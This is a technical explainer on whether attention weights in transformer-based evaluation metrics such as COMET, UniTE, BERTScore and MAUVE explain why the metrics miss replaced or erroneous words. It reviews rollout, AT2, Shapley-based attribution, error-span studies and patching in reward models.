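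None of these designs makes attention weights equal to influence. In a gated model, a word can have a weight of 0.9 in a head whose gate is almost closed, so the word adds little to the output through that head. In the Differential Transformer, a weight of −0.3 is lower than a weight of 0.01, but it adds a vector thirty times as long if the value vectors have the same length. A test of the low-attention explanation therefore has to include the gate in a gated model and use the absolute value of the weight in the Differential Transformer.

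### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

Both corrections assume that the vector at a position still represents the word there, which is only partly true from the second layer on. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the attention rollout method described earlier, which traces the weights in later layers back to the original words.

They start from a simplified layer, in which each new vector is the old vector plus an attention-weighted sum of all the old vectors. Let V hold the vectors, one per row, and let A hold the attention weights, averaged over heads, with one row per reading position. Then

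V_new = V + AV = (A + I)V

where I is again the identity matrix. Each row of A + I adds up to 2, so dividing by 2 turns the entries back into shares:

Â = (A + I) / 2

For two layers, the shares of the original words in the final vectors are the entries of the product Â₂Â₁.

In this example, a metric computes its score from the marker token. The text is "rose sharply", and the weights are invented. Each cell lists the figures for the marker, "rose" and "sharply", in that order.

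| Layer and reading position | Attention weights | Corrected shares |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, marker | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "rose" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "sharply" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, marker | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |

In layer 2, the marker gives "rose" a weight of only 0.1. To find the share of "rose" in the marker's final vector, multiply the shares along each path and add the results, a sum that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also writes out for the marker token:

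0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.23

The same calculation gives "sharply" 0.25. "Rose" therefore has almost the same share in the result as "sharply", with an eighth of its last-layer weight. More than two thirds of the share of "rose" comes from the last product, which is the path through the position of "sharply".

To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with three measures of the marker token's attention. They also compared the measures with gradients, both in this model and in a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. The table shows rank correlations for the last layer.

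| Measure | Small model, blanking | Small model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Attention flow, a related method, treats weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each word to the marker. A path's strength is then its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights.

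Rollout is a large improvement in the small model, although raw attention in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69 with the blanking effects. That first-layer correlation would be expected if mixing is the problem, because the vectors entering the first layer still belong to single words. In DistilBERT, the improvement is tiny and all the correlations are poor. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and did not use benchmarks that define relevance independently of the network.

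Rollout works badly with attention sinks. Suppose that at every position after the first, the first token receives a weight of 0.8 in each of 12 layers. After the correction, 60 percent of each vector comes from the other tokens in every layer. Over 12 layers, this share falls to 0.6¹², or 0.2 percent. Rollout would therefore attribute 99.8 percent of the final vectors to a token whose values are close to zero.

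In left-to-right models, rollout is also biased towards early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout. These weaknesses may help explain why rollout was barely better than a random ranking in the RoBERTa and DeBERTa experiments on altered reviews and articles.

### The residual connection and feed-forward networks

Rollout assumes that half of every new vector comes from the residual connection, but the true share varies by position and layer. If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1, the old vector accounts for nearly all of the result. This happens when most heads attend to a sink. According to Barbero and colleagues, if all attention went to a sink, only the residual connection would carry information forward.

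The residual connection keeps information about a replaced word available at the word's own position in later layers, which is enough for BERTScore and COMET to register the change. BLEURT needs attention to carry the information to the marker token, but this can happen in any layer. The smaller BERT has 144 heads through which the marker could attend to the word directly, and a weight from one layer covers only 12 of them.

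Feed-forward networks don't appear in attention maps at all. They can still enlarge a small difference or remove it. Consider an invented unit that computes

20 × max(0, x − 0.95)

Suppose x is 0.90 in the clean text and a low-attention replacement raises it to 1.00. The unit's output then rises from 0 to 1, ten times the change in its input. If x instead rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the output stays at 0, so the change has no effect through this unit. The attention weights could be the same in both cases.

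Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a small change in one token's starting vector can affect another position's final vector. As in rollout, the limit multiplies attention weights along each path and adds up the paths. But it also multiplies by Cᴸ, where L is the number of layers and C is the largest factor by which any layer can increase the size of a change. If C is 2 and the model has 12 layers, Cᴸ is 4,096, so the limit would still allow a large effect even if attention were low along every path.

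The limit also holds the attention weights themselves fixed, so it leaves out the shift in attention that dominated the earlier three-token example.

A measure covers these parts of the network only if it follows the whole computation, as gradients and occlusion do. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of the last layer and then works backwards layer by layer. These methods include the effect of attention, but the score they give a word does not show how much of the word's influence depended on its attention weight.

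### Heads differ in importance

An average over heads counts equally the heads that the output depends on and those that the network could do without. Researchers can tell them apart by setting a single head's output to zero and measuring how much performance drops. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for all 144 heads of BERT and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important.

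Removing heads one at a time can also underestimate their influence. If two heads perform the same function, removing either has little effect, but removing both may have a large one.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to count each head. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's response. The score of token i is

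τᵢ = Σ θₕ Aₕ(i)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, Aₕ(i) is the average weight that head h gave the token while the model generated the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. AT2 learns the coefficients as follows:

1. Generate a response to a prompt and record every head's attention weights.
2. Hide a random selection of the prompt's tokens, each with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to them in all layers and heads. Measure how probable the original response still is, and repeat this with 32 random selections.
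3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remained visible.
4. Choose the coefficients that make the predictions correlate best with the measured probabilities, on a log-odds scale, over 2,000 prompts.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once per model. AT2 then scores a new response by combining its attention weights using the stored coefficients.

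This can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two heads, A with a coefficient of 10 and B with a coefficient of 0.1.

| Word | Weight in head A | Weight in head B | Average weight | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| prices | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.16 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answering a question about field goals from an article on an American football game. One head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances mentioned in the response, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the article. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer.

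They tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with news articles and question-answering data, and on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured how far the probability of the response fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It was comparable to a method that fits a new model for every response using many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

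On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring with AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights. The method that fits a new model for every response needed at least 32 forward passes for similar performance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to discard irrelevant passages before a model answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than discarding passages by average attention did.

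These are some of the strongest results in favour of attention weights, because AT2 compares them with the measured effects of removing text. They also suggest that averaging causes much of the trouble with average attention. If attention weights contained no information about influence, no set of coefficients would have predicted the effects of removals in new texts.

The results don't apply directly to corrupted words, however, because AT2 learns the effects of removing tokens, not replacing them. A version for a learned metric could measure score drops after word replacements and use attention weights from both the clean and corrupted text. The smaller BERT would need 144 coefficients for each text, compared with the 1,024 that AT2 learns for Llama-3.1-8B.

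### Shapley values built from attention

Shapley values come from game theory and divide the result of joint work among the participants. Suppose word A alone would raise a score by 1, word B alone would leave it unchanged, and both together would raise it by 3. A adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. B adds 0 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its value is 1. With N words, the calculation averages over every order in which the words could join.

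The exact calculation normally requires running the network on every possible subset of words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* avoids this by computing each subset's value from attention weights. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero, and averages over layers and heads. One version counts only the marker token's attention to the words in the subset, and another counts the attention between pairs of those words.

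The paper tested these versions on BERT classifiers. The table shows the average fall in the model's output for the predicted class after masking the highest-ranked words, so a larger fall is better. SHAP, a standard way to approximate Shapley values, masks words and runs the full model.

| Ranking | SST-2 reviews | IMDb reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Marker's attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
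| Marker's attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Attention between words × positive gradient | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

By one of the paper's three measures, the marker version with gradients was about as good as SHAP on SST-2 and better on IMDb. SHAP did better on IMDb by the other two. In this version, a word adds the same amount to every subset, so, as the paper acknowledges, its Shapley value is just the input number rescaled. The improvement over raw attention must therefore come from the gradients, not the game theory.

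The versions that count attention between words do use the Shapley calculation, but they performed worse. All of these versions also assume that information reaches the output mainly through attention, so they don't solve the residual and feed-forward problem.

The main decision in any Shapley method is what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that this choice causes much of the disagreement between Shapley-based explanations. In a word-replacement test, the natural choice is to treat the corrupted text as the reference. If only one word differs between the two texts, its Shapley value is exactly the score drop, and every other word gets zero. The influence of a replacement is thus easy to measure without attention, and the corrections to attention are needed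 only to find out why that influence was small.

### Which correction matters most for a low-attention word?

The main concern depends on which weight was low, and for the marker token's weight in the last layer, it is mixing across layers. A norm-based correction multiplies the weight by a length, so a weight of zero stays zero, and in BERT the correction usually changes the result by about a fifth. Removing a sink raises all the remaining weights in a head by the same factor, so the low-attention word still ranks low in that head. But mixing can make a word with no last-layer attention decisive, as happened with the pronouns in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM.

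An average over all layers and heads already includes the earlier layers, so the larger concern with it is that it treats every head as equally important. AT2 is the best available correction for this, and its results come from much larger models than those where rollout did well.

AT2 may also partly correct for mixing, because its inputs include weights from early layers, where vectors still mostly represent single words. For a learned metric, fitting coefficients for individual heads to measured score drops therefore makes more sense than applying rollout, which fixes the path calculation in advance and cannot discount a sink.

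## Does attention inside a learned metric fall on the errors?

In translation metrics, mistranslated words tend to receive somewhat more attention than correct ones, at least in the heads researchers selected for this purpose. In UniTE's five best heads, a wrong word ranked above a correct one in about 66 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for a random ranking. This counts against the simplest low-attention explanation, that errors generally receive little attention. But it doesn't show that the attention affected the score, and the errors a metric misses could still be the ones with low weights.

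### Comparing importance scores with error spans

*The Inside Story* ranked the tokens of each translation by importance and compared the rankings with error spans, the stretches of text that human experts had marked as wrong. It covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, with over 15,000 translations of news and TED talks for each pair. It used an existing version of COMET and trained its own UniTE on the ratings COMET had been trained on, about a million in all. Both metrics start from the large version of XLM-R and agree with human ratings about equally well, so they differ mainly in that COMET encodes each text separately and UniTE encodes them together.

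The paper calculated each token's importance in four ways. Embedding alignment compares the token's vector with the vectors of the reference, the source or both, and keeps the highest cosine similarity, much as BERTScore does. A token without a close match is a suspected error. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient at the token's starting vector. The third method uses the attention weights that the token receives in a head, and the fourth multiplies those weights by the length of the gradient at the token's value vector in the same head.

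Two measures describe how well a ranking matches the error spans. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Recall@K is the share of the wrong words that appear among the K highest-ranked words, with K equal to the number of wrong words. Suppose the reference is "Prices dropped steeply in May" and the translation is "Prices rose sharply in March", with these invented importance scores:

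| Word | Importance | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.10 | no |
| rose | 0.30 | yes |
| sharply | 0.35 | no |
| in | 0.05 | no |
| March | 0.20 | yes |

The wrong word has the higher score in four of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct word, so the AUC is 0.67. The two highest-ranked words are "sharply" and "rose", so Recall@K is 0.5.

The table shows the AUCs from *The Inside Story*, averaged over the three language pairs. The alignment figure for COMET uses only the reference because that setting worked best.

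| Metric | Alignment | Gradient | Attention | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE, source only | 0.604 | 0.576 | 0.620 | 0.660 |
| UniTE, reference only | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| UniTE, source and reference | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| COMET | 0.679 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.669 |

All of these are above chance, but none is high. UniTE with source and reference had an AUC of 0.693 and a Recall@K of 0.351, so the top-ranked words included only about a third of the wrong ones. Gradients raised the AUC of attention from 0.657 to 0.736 for English to German, but only from 0.670 to 0.674 for Chinese to English.

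### COMET's attention does not depend on the reference

COMET runs the translation through XLM-R separately from the source and reference, so the attention weights on the translation's words don't depend on either. In the translation "Prices rose sharply", for example, "rose" is an error if the reference is "Prices dropped steeply" and correct if it is "Prices climbed steeply", but it has the same weights in both cases.

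COMET's AUC of 0.608 for attention must therefore come from properties of the translation itself, such as awkward phrasing and unusual words, which often accompany errors. A fluent replacement that only contradicts the reference has no such property, and fluent replacements are the hard case in a word-replacement test. The gradient does depend on the reference, because the score does, which may be why multiplying attention by the gradient raises the AUC to 0.669.

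Embedding alignment agrees with the annotators nearly as well without any training on human ratings, which is a different problem. *The Inside Story* also calculated it with the vectors of XLM-R before that training, and the AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.679 for COMET. Over nine tenths of COMET's margin above chance was therefore already there. The paper concludes that training on ratings aligns the vectors better with translation errors, which is true, but the effect is small. Without that training, XLM-R doesn't produce a quality score, so its alignment can't be an explanation of one.

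### What the gradient adds to attention

In a single head with one reading position, multiplying attention by the gradient doesn't change the ranking at all. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. The value vⱼ enters that output only after multiplication by the attention weight aⱼ, so the gradient at vⱼ is aⱼg. The combined importance is then

aⱼ × ‖aⱼg‖ = aⱼ² ‖g‖

The length of g is the same for every token, and squaring positive weights preserves their order, so the gradient can change the ranking only when the calculation combines several reading positions or heads. It then gives more weight to the positions or heads that the score is sensitive to.

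UniTE's increase from 0.659 to 0.693 therefore suggests that errors receive more attention in the places that matter for the score. This is the paper's best evidence of a link between attention to errors and the score. Part of the increase could come from the squaring, which favours heads with a few large weights over heads with many small ones.

### Which heads went into the attention figures?

For both attention methods, *The Inside Story* combined the five best of XLM-R's 384 heads, but it doesn't report which data it used to choose them. With thousands of translations, heads that ignore errors are unlikely to reach an AUC of 0.66 by luck. The larger concern is that five heads chosen for attending to errors may not be representative of the other 379.

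The practice goes back to a 2021 competition on quality estimation, the task of scoring a translation against its source without a reference translation. In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) tested every attention head of a model built on XLM-R. For Romanian-to-English translations, the AUC of individual heads ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. An AUC of 0.39 means that the correct word received more attention than the wrong one in most comparisons.

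The AUC depended heavily on the layer. When Treviso and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer, it rose from 0.52 in the first layer to 0.74 in the nineteenth, then fell back to 0.52 in the twenty-fourth and last. Anyone who had measured only this model's last layer would have concluded that attention was unrelated to errors.

Treviso and colleagues entered the competition's track that did not allow training on word-level error labels, but they used such labels to find the good heads, which is a mild form of the same supervision. Still, the pattern held on new data. Their final entry, which combined selected heads from several models and multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector, reached an AUC of 0.881 on the official Romanian-to-English test.

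A year later, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) introduced the multiplication by gradients and the combination of five heads in *CometKiwi*. They used half of their development data for development and the other half for testing. The table shows the average of AUC, Recall@K and average precision, a related measure. The first set of translations had error labels based on human corrections, and the second had error spans marked by experts.

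| Method | Corrected translations | Expert error spans |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × value length, the 2021 method | 0.562 | 0.510 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.563 | 0.524 |
| Attention × gradient, five heads combined | 0.588 | 0.563 |

Combining heads helped more than adding gradients. With a different underlying language model, a single head with gradients scored 0.485 on the expert error spans, which was worse than the 2021 method. These figures suggest that the choice of heads mattered at least as much as adding gradients, although Rei and colleagues describe the combination of attention and gradients as the best strategy and it won the competition.

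They also tried to find useful heads without error labels. In this version of CometKiwi, called Head Mix, the network learns a coefficient for each head while it learns to predict quality. The score depends on the sum of the heads' outputs weighted by these coefficients, which can be zero. Head Mix located errors slightly better on the corrected translations and slightly worse on the expert spans.

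To test the low-attention explanation, researchers should first find the attention heads that affect the score and then check how much attention wrong words receive in those heads. Selecting heads because they attend to errors only shows that such heads exist, and the score may depend on other heads.

The way the papers combine token scores into word scores may also inflate the agreement. Treviso and colleagues got their best results by summing the scores of a word's tokens, and CometKiwi does the same. Summing favours rare words because they split into more tokens. If translation systems make more mistakes on rare words, errors will rank higher even when each of their tokens receives ordinary attention.

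### Do the highlights explain the score?

Agreement with error spans shows that an explanation is plausible. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) lists measuring plausibility among the competition's main objectives. Annotators rated each translation on a scale and highlighted the words that justified any rating below perfect. A word counted as wrong if most annotators had highlighted it.

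The system translated a Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted the date. The entry from Treviso and colleagues gave its highest scores to "Austria" and "withdrawal". An alternative set of labels, made by comparing the translation with a corrected version, marked every word as an error because the correction had changed the word order.

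Annotators also disagree, which limits how well any ranking can do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Fomicheva and colleagues measured agreement of 0.42 to 0.67 on individual words. They cite 0.25 to 0.34 for a more detailed scheme that also classifies each error. The labels in *The Inside Story* follow the same general approach as that scheme.

In *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) describe the next edition, WMT's *Task 2*, which had the broader aim of studying whether scoring systems behave as humans would. They reason that if a system estimates quality reasonably well, an explanation drawn from it should point to the translation errors. The task ranked entries by Recall@K.

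But a metric can give a reasonable score for a different reason, or an unreasonable score for a reason that a faithful explanation would reveal. *The Inside Story* describes a German translation with one major error, the verb "griffen". COMET gave it a low score of 0.68, but the explanation highlighted correct words instead. The paper calls the score consistent with the highlights, though both disagree with the experts. If COMET lowered its score because of those correct words, the highlights were faithful, yet the AUC penalises them.

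Low agreement can thus come from either a poor explanation or a poor metric. Leiter, Nguyen and Eger (2022) make the same point in *BMX* about importance scores from metrics that are often wrong. High agreement is also ambiguous, as Treviso and colleagues show in a second result, where they compare attention with other attribution methods on the same Romanian-to-English model.

| Method | AUC for the translation's words |
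|---|---|
| Attention × value length | 0.814 |
| Attention | 0.789 |
| Gradient × the token's vector | 0.678 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.656 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.589 |

Leave-one-out measures a word's influence directly, here by replacing the word with a mask symbol. It found errors only slightly better than chance, while attention did much better. If attention closely followed influence as measured by masking, the two methods would have agreed with the annotators about equally well. Gradients show the same pattern in *The Inside Story*, where they cover the whole computation but had the lowest AUC for every metric.

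This comparison is not quite fair to leave-one-out, because Treviso and colleagues could choose the best of 384 heads, whereas leave-one-out produces a single ranking. Also, as described earlier, the model may guess a masked word. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement with annotators as a measure of influence.

Treviso and colleagues also report a result that comes closer to testing the scoring form. They plotted each translation's predicted quality against how well their best attention ranking located its errors, and the ranking did worse on translations that the model rated highly. The low-attention explanation predicts this, because a model that overlooks errors should rate the translation too highly.

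They suggest a simpler reason, that highly rated translations contain fewer errors. They measured average precision, which depends heavily on the number of errors. In a text of twenty words, a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.18 if one word is wrong and about 0.57 if ten are. The pattern could therefore appear even if attention located errors equally well in good and bad translations. Repeating the analysis with AUC would remove this effect, because a random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 however many errors there are. Comparing translations with equally serious errors but different predicted scores would also help.

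### Negations, names and numbers

The expert error spans in *The Inside Story* come mostly from good translations with minor errors. To test serious errors, the paper used a program to corrupt correct Chinese-to-English translations. It describes 2,610 corrupted translations, and its breakdown lists 978 with a wrong name, 669 with a reversed meaning, 530 with inserted text and 432 with a wrong number. In one, a peace initiative "proposed by Vietnam" became one "proposed by Russia". In another, an exhibition "open until July 29" became one open "until July 2018".

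The explanations generally located these errors better than the minor ones, with gains in Recall@K of up to nearly 30 percent for some types. Inserted text was the easiest to find. UniTE's explanations did better than COMET's, which were weakest on errors of only a word or two. Giving UniTE the source as well as the reference helped mainly with errors in numbers.

The paper's hypothesis about separate encoding is reasonable. A metric that encodes each sentence separately may give "29" and "2018" similar vectors because both are numbers in a date. In UniTE, the position of "2018" can attend directly to "29" in the reference, so the metric can detect the mismatch. The two metrics also share an encoder and training data, which rules out some other causes.

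But the comparison changed the explanation method along with the metric. It used the best method for each, embedding alignment for COMET and attention × gradient for UniTE. Alignment flags tokens without a close match, so it will miss a wrong number that resembles the right one even if the error strongly affects COMET's score. *The Inside Story* also acknowledges that it did not examine how COMET turns the sentence vectors into a score.

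Poor localisation is therefore weak evidence that COMET underrates these errors, although other work had found its scores less sensitive to changed numbers and names than to changed nouns. A better test of the hypothesis would apply attention × gradient to both metrics and report how much the score drops for each corrupted translation. If COMET's scores fell as far as UniTE's, separate encoding would have affected only the explanations.

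### Metrics that learn to mark errors

Instead of looking for errors in the attention weights, developers can train a metric to mark them. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, did this with about 176,000 annotated translations in 14 language pairs, some with synthetic errors, after first training on about a million ratings. The network outputs a quality score from the marker token's vector, and it also labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The training objective combines the two tasks:

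L = (1 − λ) L_score + λ L_labels

The number λ sets the balance between them and changes during training. When a reference is available, the network runs three times, once with the source, once with the reference and once with both, and xCOMET averages the labels from the three runs. It then calculates a penalty e by adding 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical error, as in the rating scheme described earlier. The error-based score is (25 − e) / 25, with a minimum of zero. It makes up two ninths of the final score, and the three directly predicted scores make up the rest.

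If xCOMET labels "rose" as a critical error in an otherwise correct translation, the error-based score falls by 10/25, or 0.4, and the final score falls by 0.4 × 2/9, about 0.09, even if the three predicted scores stay the same. For this part of the score, the marked errors are a faithful explanation by design, unlike high attention weights. For the remaining seven ninths, the marked errors are only a parallel prediction by the same network.

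The design also changes which attention matters. The label for "rose" comes from the vector at its own position, so the word can lower the score even if the marker token doesn't attend to it. But that vector must contain enough information to reveal the error, so the position of "rose" probably has to attend to "dropped" in the reference, either directly or through other words. This kind of metric could still miss an error because of low attention, but the low attention would be from the wrong word's position to the reference.

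Guerreiro and colleagues report that xCOMET identifies most localised critical errors. Treviso and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with attention, because they also entered models trained on word-level labels. These are the AUCs for their official entries:

| Languages | Attention × value length | Trained to label words |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 0.881 | 0.940 |
| Estonian to English | 0.824 | 0.922 |
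| Russian to German | 0.755 | 0.806 |
| German to Chinese | 0.707 | 0.673 |

Training on labels helped most for the first two language pairs, which were in the training data. Attention did slightly better for German to Chinese, which was not. So attention can help find errors when there are few labels, whether or not it explains the score.

### Attribution and patching in reward models

Some evidence from reward models suggests that reading components' contributions from a network's internals can give the wrong idea of what drives the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways of measuring the importance of components in Skywork and ArmoRM, two open reward models based on Llama 3. The 64 components were the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the 32 layers, so the results concern whole parts of a layer, not the attention weights on particular words.

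The first measure is component attribution. A model like Skywork multiplies the last token's final vector by a fixed vector w to get the score. Because of the residual connections, that final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added. Apart from a final rescaling step, the score is therefore also a sum:

score = w·(starting vector) + Σ w·(attention output) + Σ w·(feed-forward output) + constant

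Each term is one component's contribution. The second measure, patching, is an intervention that runs the model on a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the score changes.

The two measures did not agree. Across the 64 components, their rank correlation averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. When Skywork judged one pair of responses about helpfulness, the last three feed-forward parts had the largest contributions, up to 5.60, but patching them changed almost nothing. Patching the first layers had the largest effects, with 30.31 for the first feed-forward part.

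Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can make up for a missing late component, but later layers can't repair damage to an early one. The claim about early components is convincing, because a change in the first layer alters the input to every later one. But the claim about late components doesn't work for the last feed-forward part, which has no later layers to compensate for it. That part may have added similar amounts to both responses, in which case its contribution could be large without explaining why one scored higher.

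The same distinction applies to a word-replacement test. A component or an attention weight can contribute a lot to the scores of both the clean and the corrupted text without contributing to the drop between them. Patching between the two texts would measure its contribution to the drop. The correlations are preliminary because each average covers only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair on one high-end processor, while attribution took about ten seconds.

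## Why do learned metrics miss some replaced words?

MAUVE scores computed with the default GPT-2 vectors hardly change when gibberish replaces the beginning of every text. He et al. attributed this to GPT-2's attention, which may be partly right, but other causes could produce the same result. For most metrics, the evidence points to two simpler causes: a single wrong word is a small part of a text, and its vector is often close to the right word's vector.

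For the MAUVE test, He and colleagues took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. Half served as the human reference texts and half as the texts to score, so the score before corruption should be close to 1. They then either shuffled ten consecutive tokens at the start, middle or end of every scored text or replaced them with random tokens. They also ran MAUVE with vectors from RoBERTa and from ELECTRA, another model that processes text in both directions.

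| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 (−1.3%) | 0.037 (−96.1%) | 0.025 (−97.4%) |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 (−6.5%) | 0.100 (−89.7%) | 0.032 (−96.6%) |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 (−99.4%) | 0.036 (−96.3%) | 0.010 (−99.0%) |
| Shuffled tokens, start | 0.916 (−4.7%) | 0.342 (−64.7%) | 0.044 (−95.5%) |
| Shuffled tokens, middle | 0.943 (−1.8%) | 0.603 (−37.8%) | 0.164 (−83.1%) |
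| Shuffled tokens, end | 0.020 (−97.9%) | 0.242 (−75.0%) | 0.041 (−95.7%) |

With GPT-2, random tokens at the start of the text lowered the score by 0.012, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.016 across five runs. He et al. plotted the attention weights and found that most of GPT-2's attention stays near the reading position, while RoBERTa attends heavily to particular tokens regardless of the reading position. They concluded that GPT-2's vectors contain less information from distant parts of the text.

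### Does GPT-2's attention explain the result?

The plots are weak evidence because they cover only two randomly chosen paragraphs, cut to 200 tokens. He and colleagues describe the pattern as typical, but their average over layers and heads can hide a few heads that attend to much earlier tokens. Even when attention is mostly local, information from the start of a text can still reach later tokens through successive layers. The large GPT-2 model has 36 layers, so a path that goes back only seven tokens per layer spans 252 tokens. Information may fade along such a path, but the plots don't measure how much.

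Nobody changed the attention weights directly either. The models in the comparison with RoBERTa differ in reading direction and training task as well as attention pattern, so any of the three could be responsible for the difference in results.

The very large drop for errors at the end can be explained without attention. MAUVE uses only the vector at the final token. Because He and colleagues trimmed each paragraph to its last full sentence, nearly all the clean texts end in a punctuation mark. Ten random tokens at the end usually put a word there instead, and GPT-2's vector at a word will differ from its vector at a full stop even if the rest of the text is the same.

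The truncation test in He et al. fits this account. When they cut tokens off the end of the texts, MAUVE's score with GPT-2 fell sharply at the smallest cut and then stayed about the same with longer cuts. They attribute this to GPT-2's local attention as well. But if the score depends mainly on the last token, longer cuts would make little further difference, because the smallest cut already removes the final full stop.

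Low attention is a reasonable explanation for the small drops caused by errors at the start and in the middle, but MAUVE's clustering is another. This test used about 100 clusters, so an early error may move a text's final vector without changing its cluster, which leaves the score unchanged.

Measuring the distance between GPT-2's final vectors for the clean and corrupted texts would help show whether information about the error is lost inside GPT-2 or in MAUVE's clustering. If the vectors are almost identical, the loss happened inside GPT-2, and forcing more attention onto the early error would test whether attention was the reason. If they are clearly different, the loss happened in the clustering. Averaging GPT-2's vectors over the whole text would show how much of MAUVE's failure to detect the error comes from using only the last vector.

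### One wrong word in an average

In BERTScore, simple arithmetic can make a drop small. Suppose a translation has 20 equally weighted tokens, each with a similarity of 1.0 to its match in the reference. Someone replaces one token, its similarity falls to 0.8, and the other 19 stay the same. The average is then

(19 × 1.0 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.99

The drop is 0.01 whatever attention the word received. In a text of 100 tokens it would be 0.002.

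Attention affects the score only through the other 19 tokens, whose vectors may take in information from the wrong word. If the wrong word's similarity fell by 0.2 and each of the others fell by 0.01, the score would drop by (0.2 + 0.19) / 20, or about 0.02. Low attention to the wrong word could remove the 0.19 and roughly halve the drop, which would be small either way. COMET dilutes the difference in the same way when it averages the token vectors, although the small network that follows can enlarge it again.

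Translations that differ from a good one in only one respect help show whether real metrics behave like this. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of 31,000 such examples, *DEMETR*. They started with 1,000 sentences from ten languages, mostly translated into English by Google Translate, and fixed or replaced the poor translations. They then damaged the translations in 35 ways, manually checked most kinds of damage, and graded each kind as minor, major or critical. The reference translations are 15 to 25 words long.

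Learned metrics rarely got the direction wrong. BERTScore gave the damaged version a lower score in 98.1 percent of cases, the same figure as a newer version of BLEURT, and COMET did so in 94.8 percent. BLEU managed only 78.7 percent. The weakness was in the size of the drops. To compare metrics with different scales, Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation:

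z = (S(r, t) − S(r, t′)) / (S(r, t) − S(r, empty))

S(r, t) is the score of translation t against reference r, and t′ is the damaged translation. A z of 0.05 means that the error cost a twentieth as much as losing the whole translation. (Most metrics reject an empty text, so they used a single full stop.) These are the average ratios they quote for BERTScore:

| Damage | Severity | Ratio z |
|---|---|---|
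| Wrong number | critical | 0.044 |
| Wrong gender, such as "she" for "he" | critical | 0.067 |
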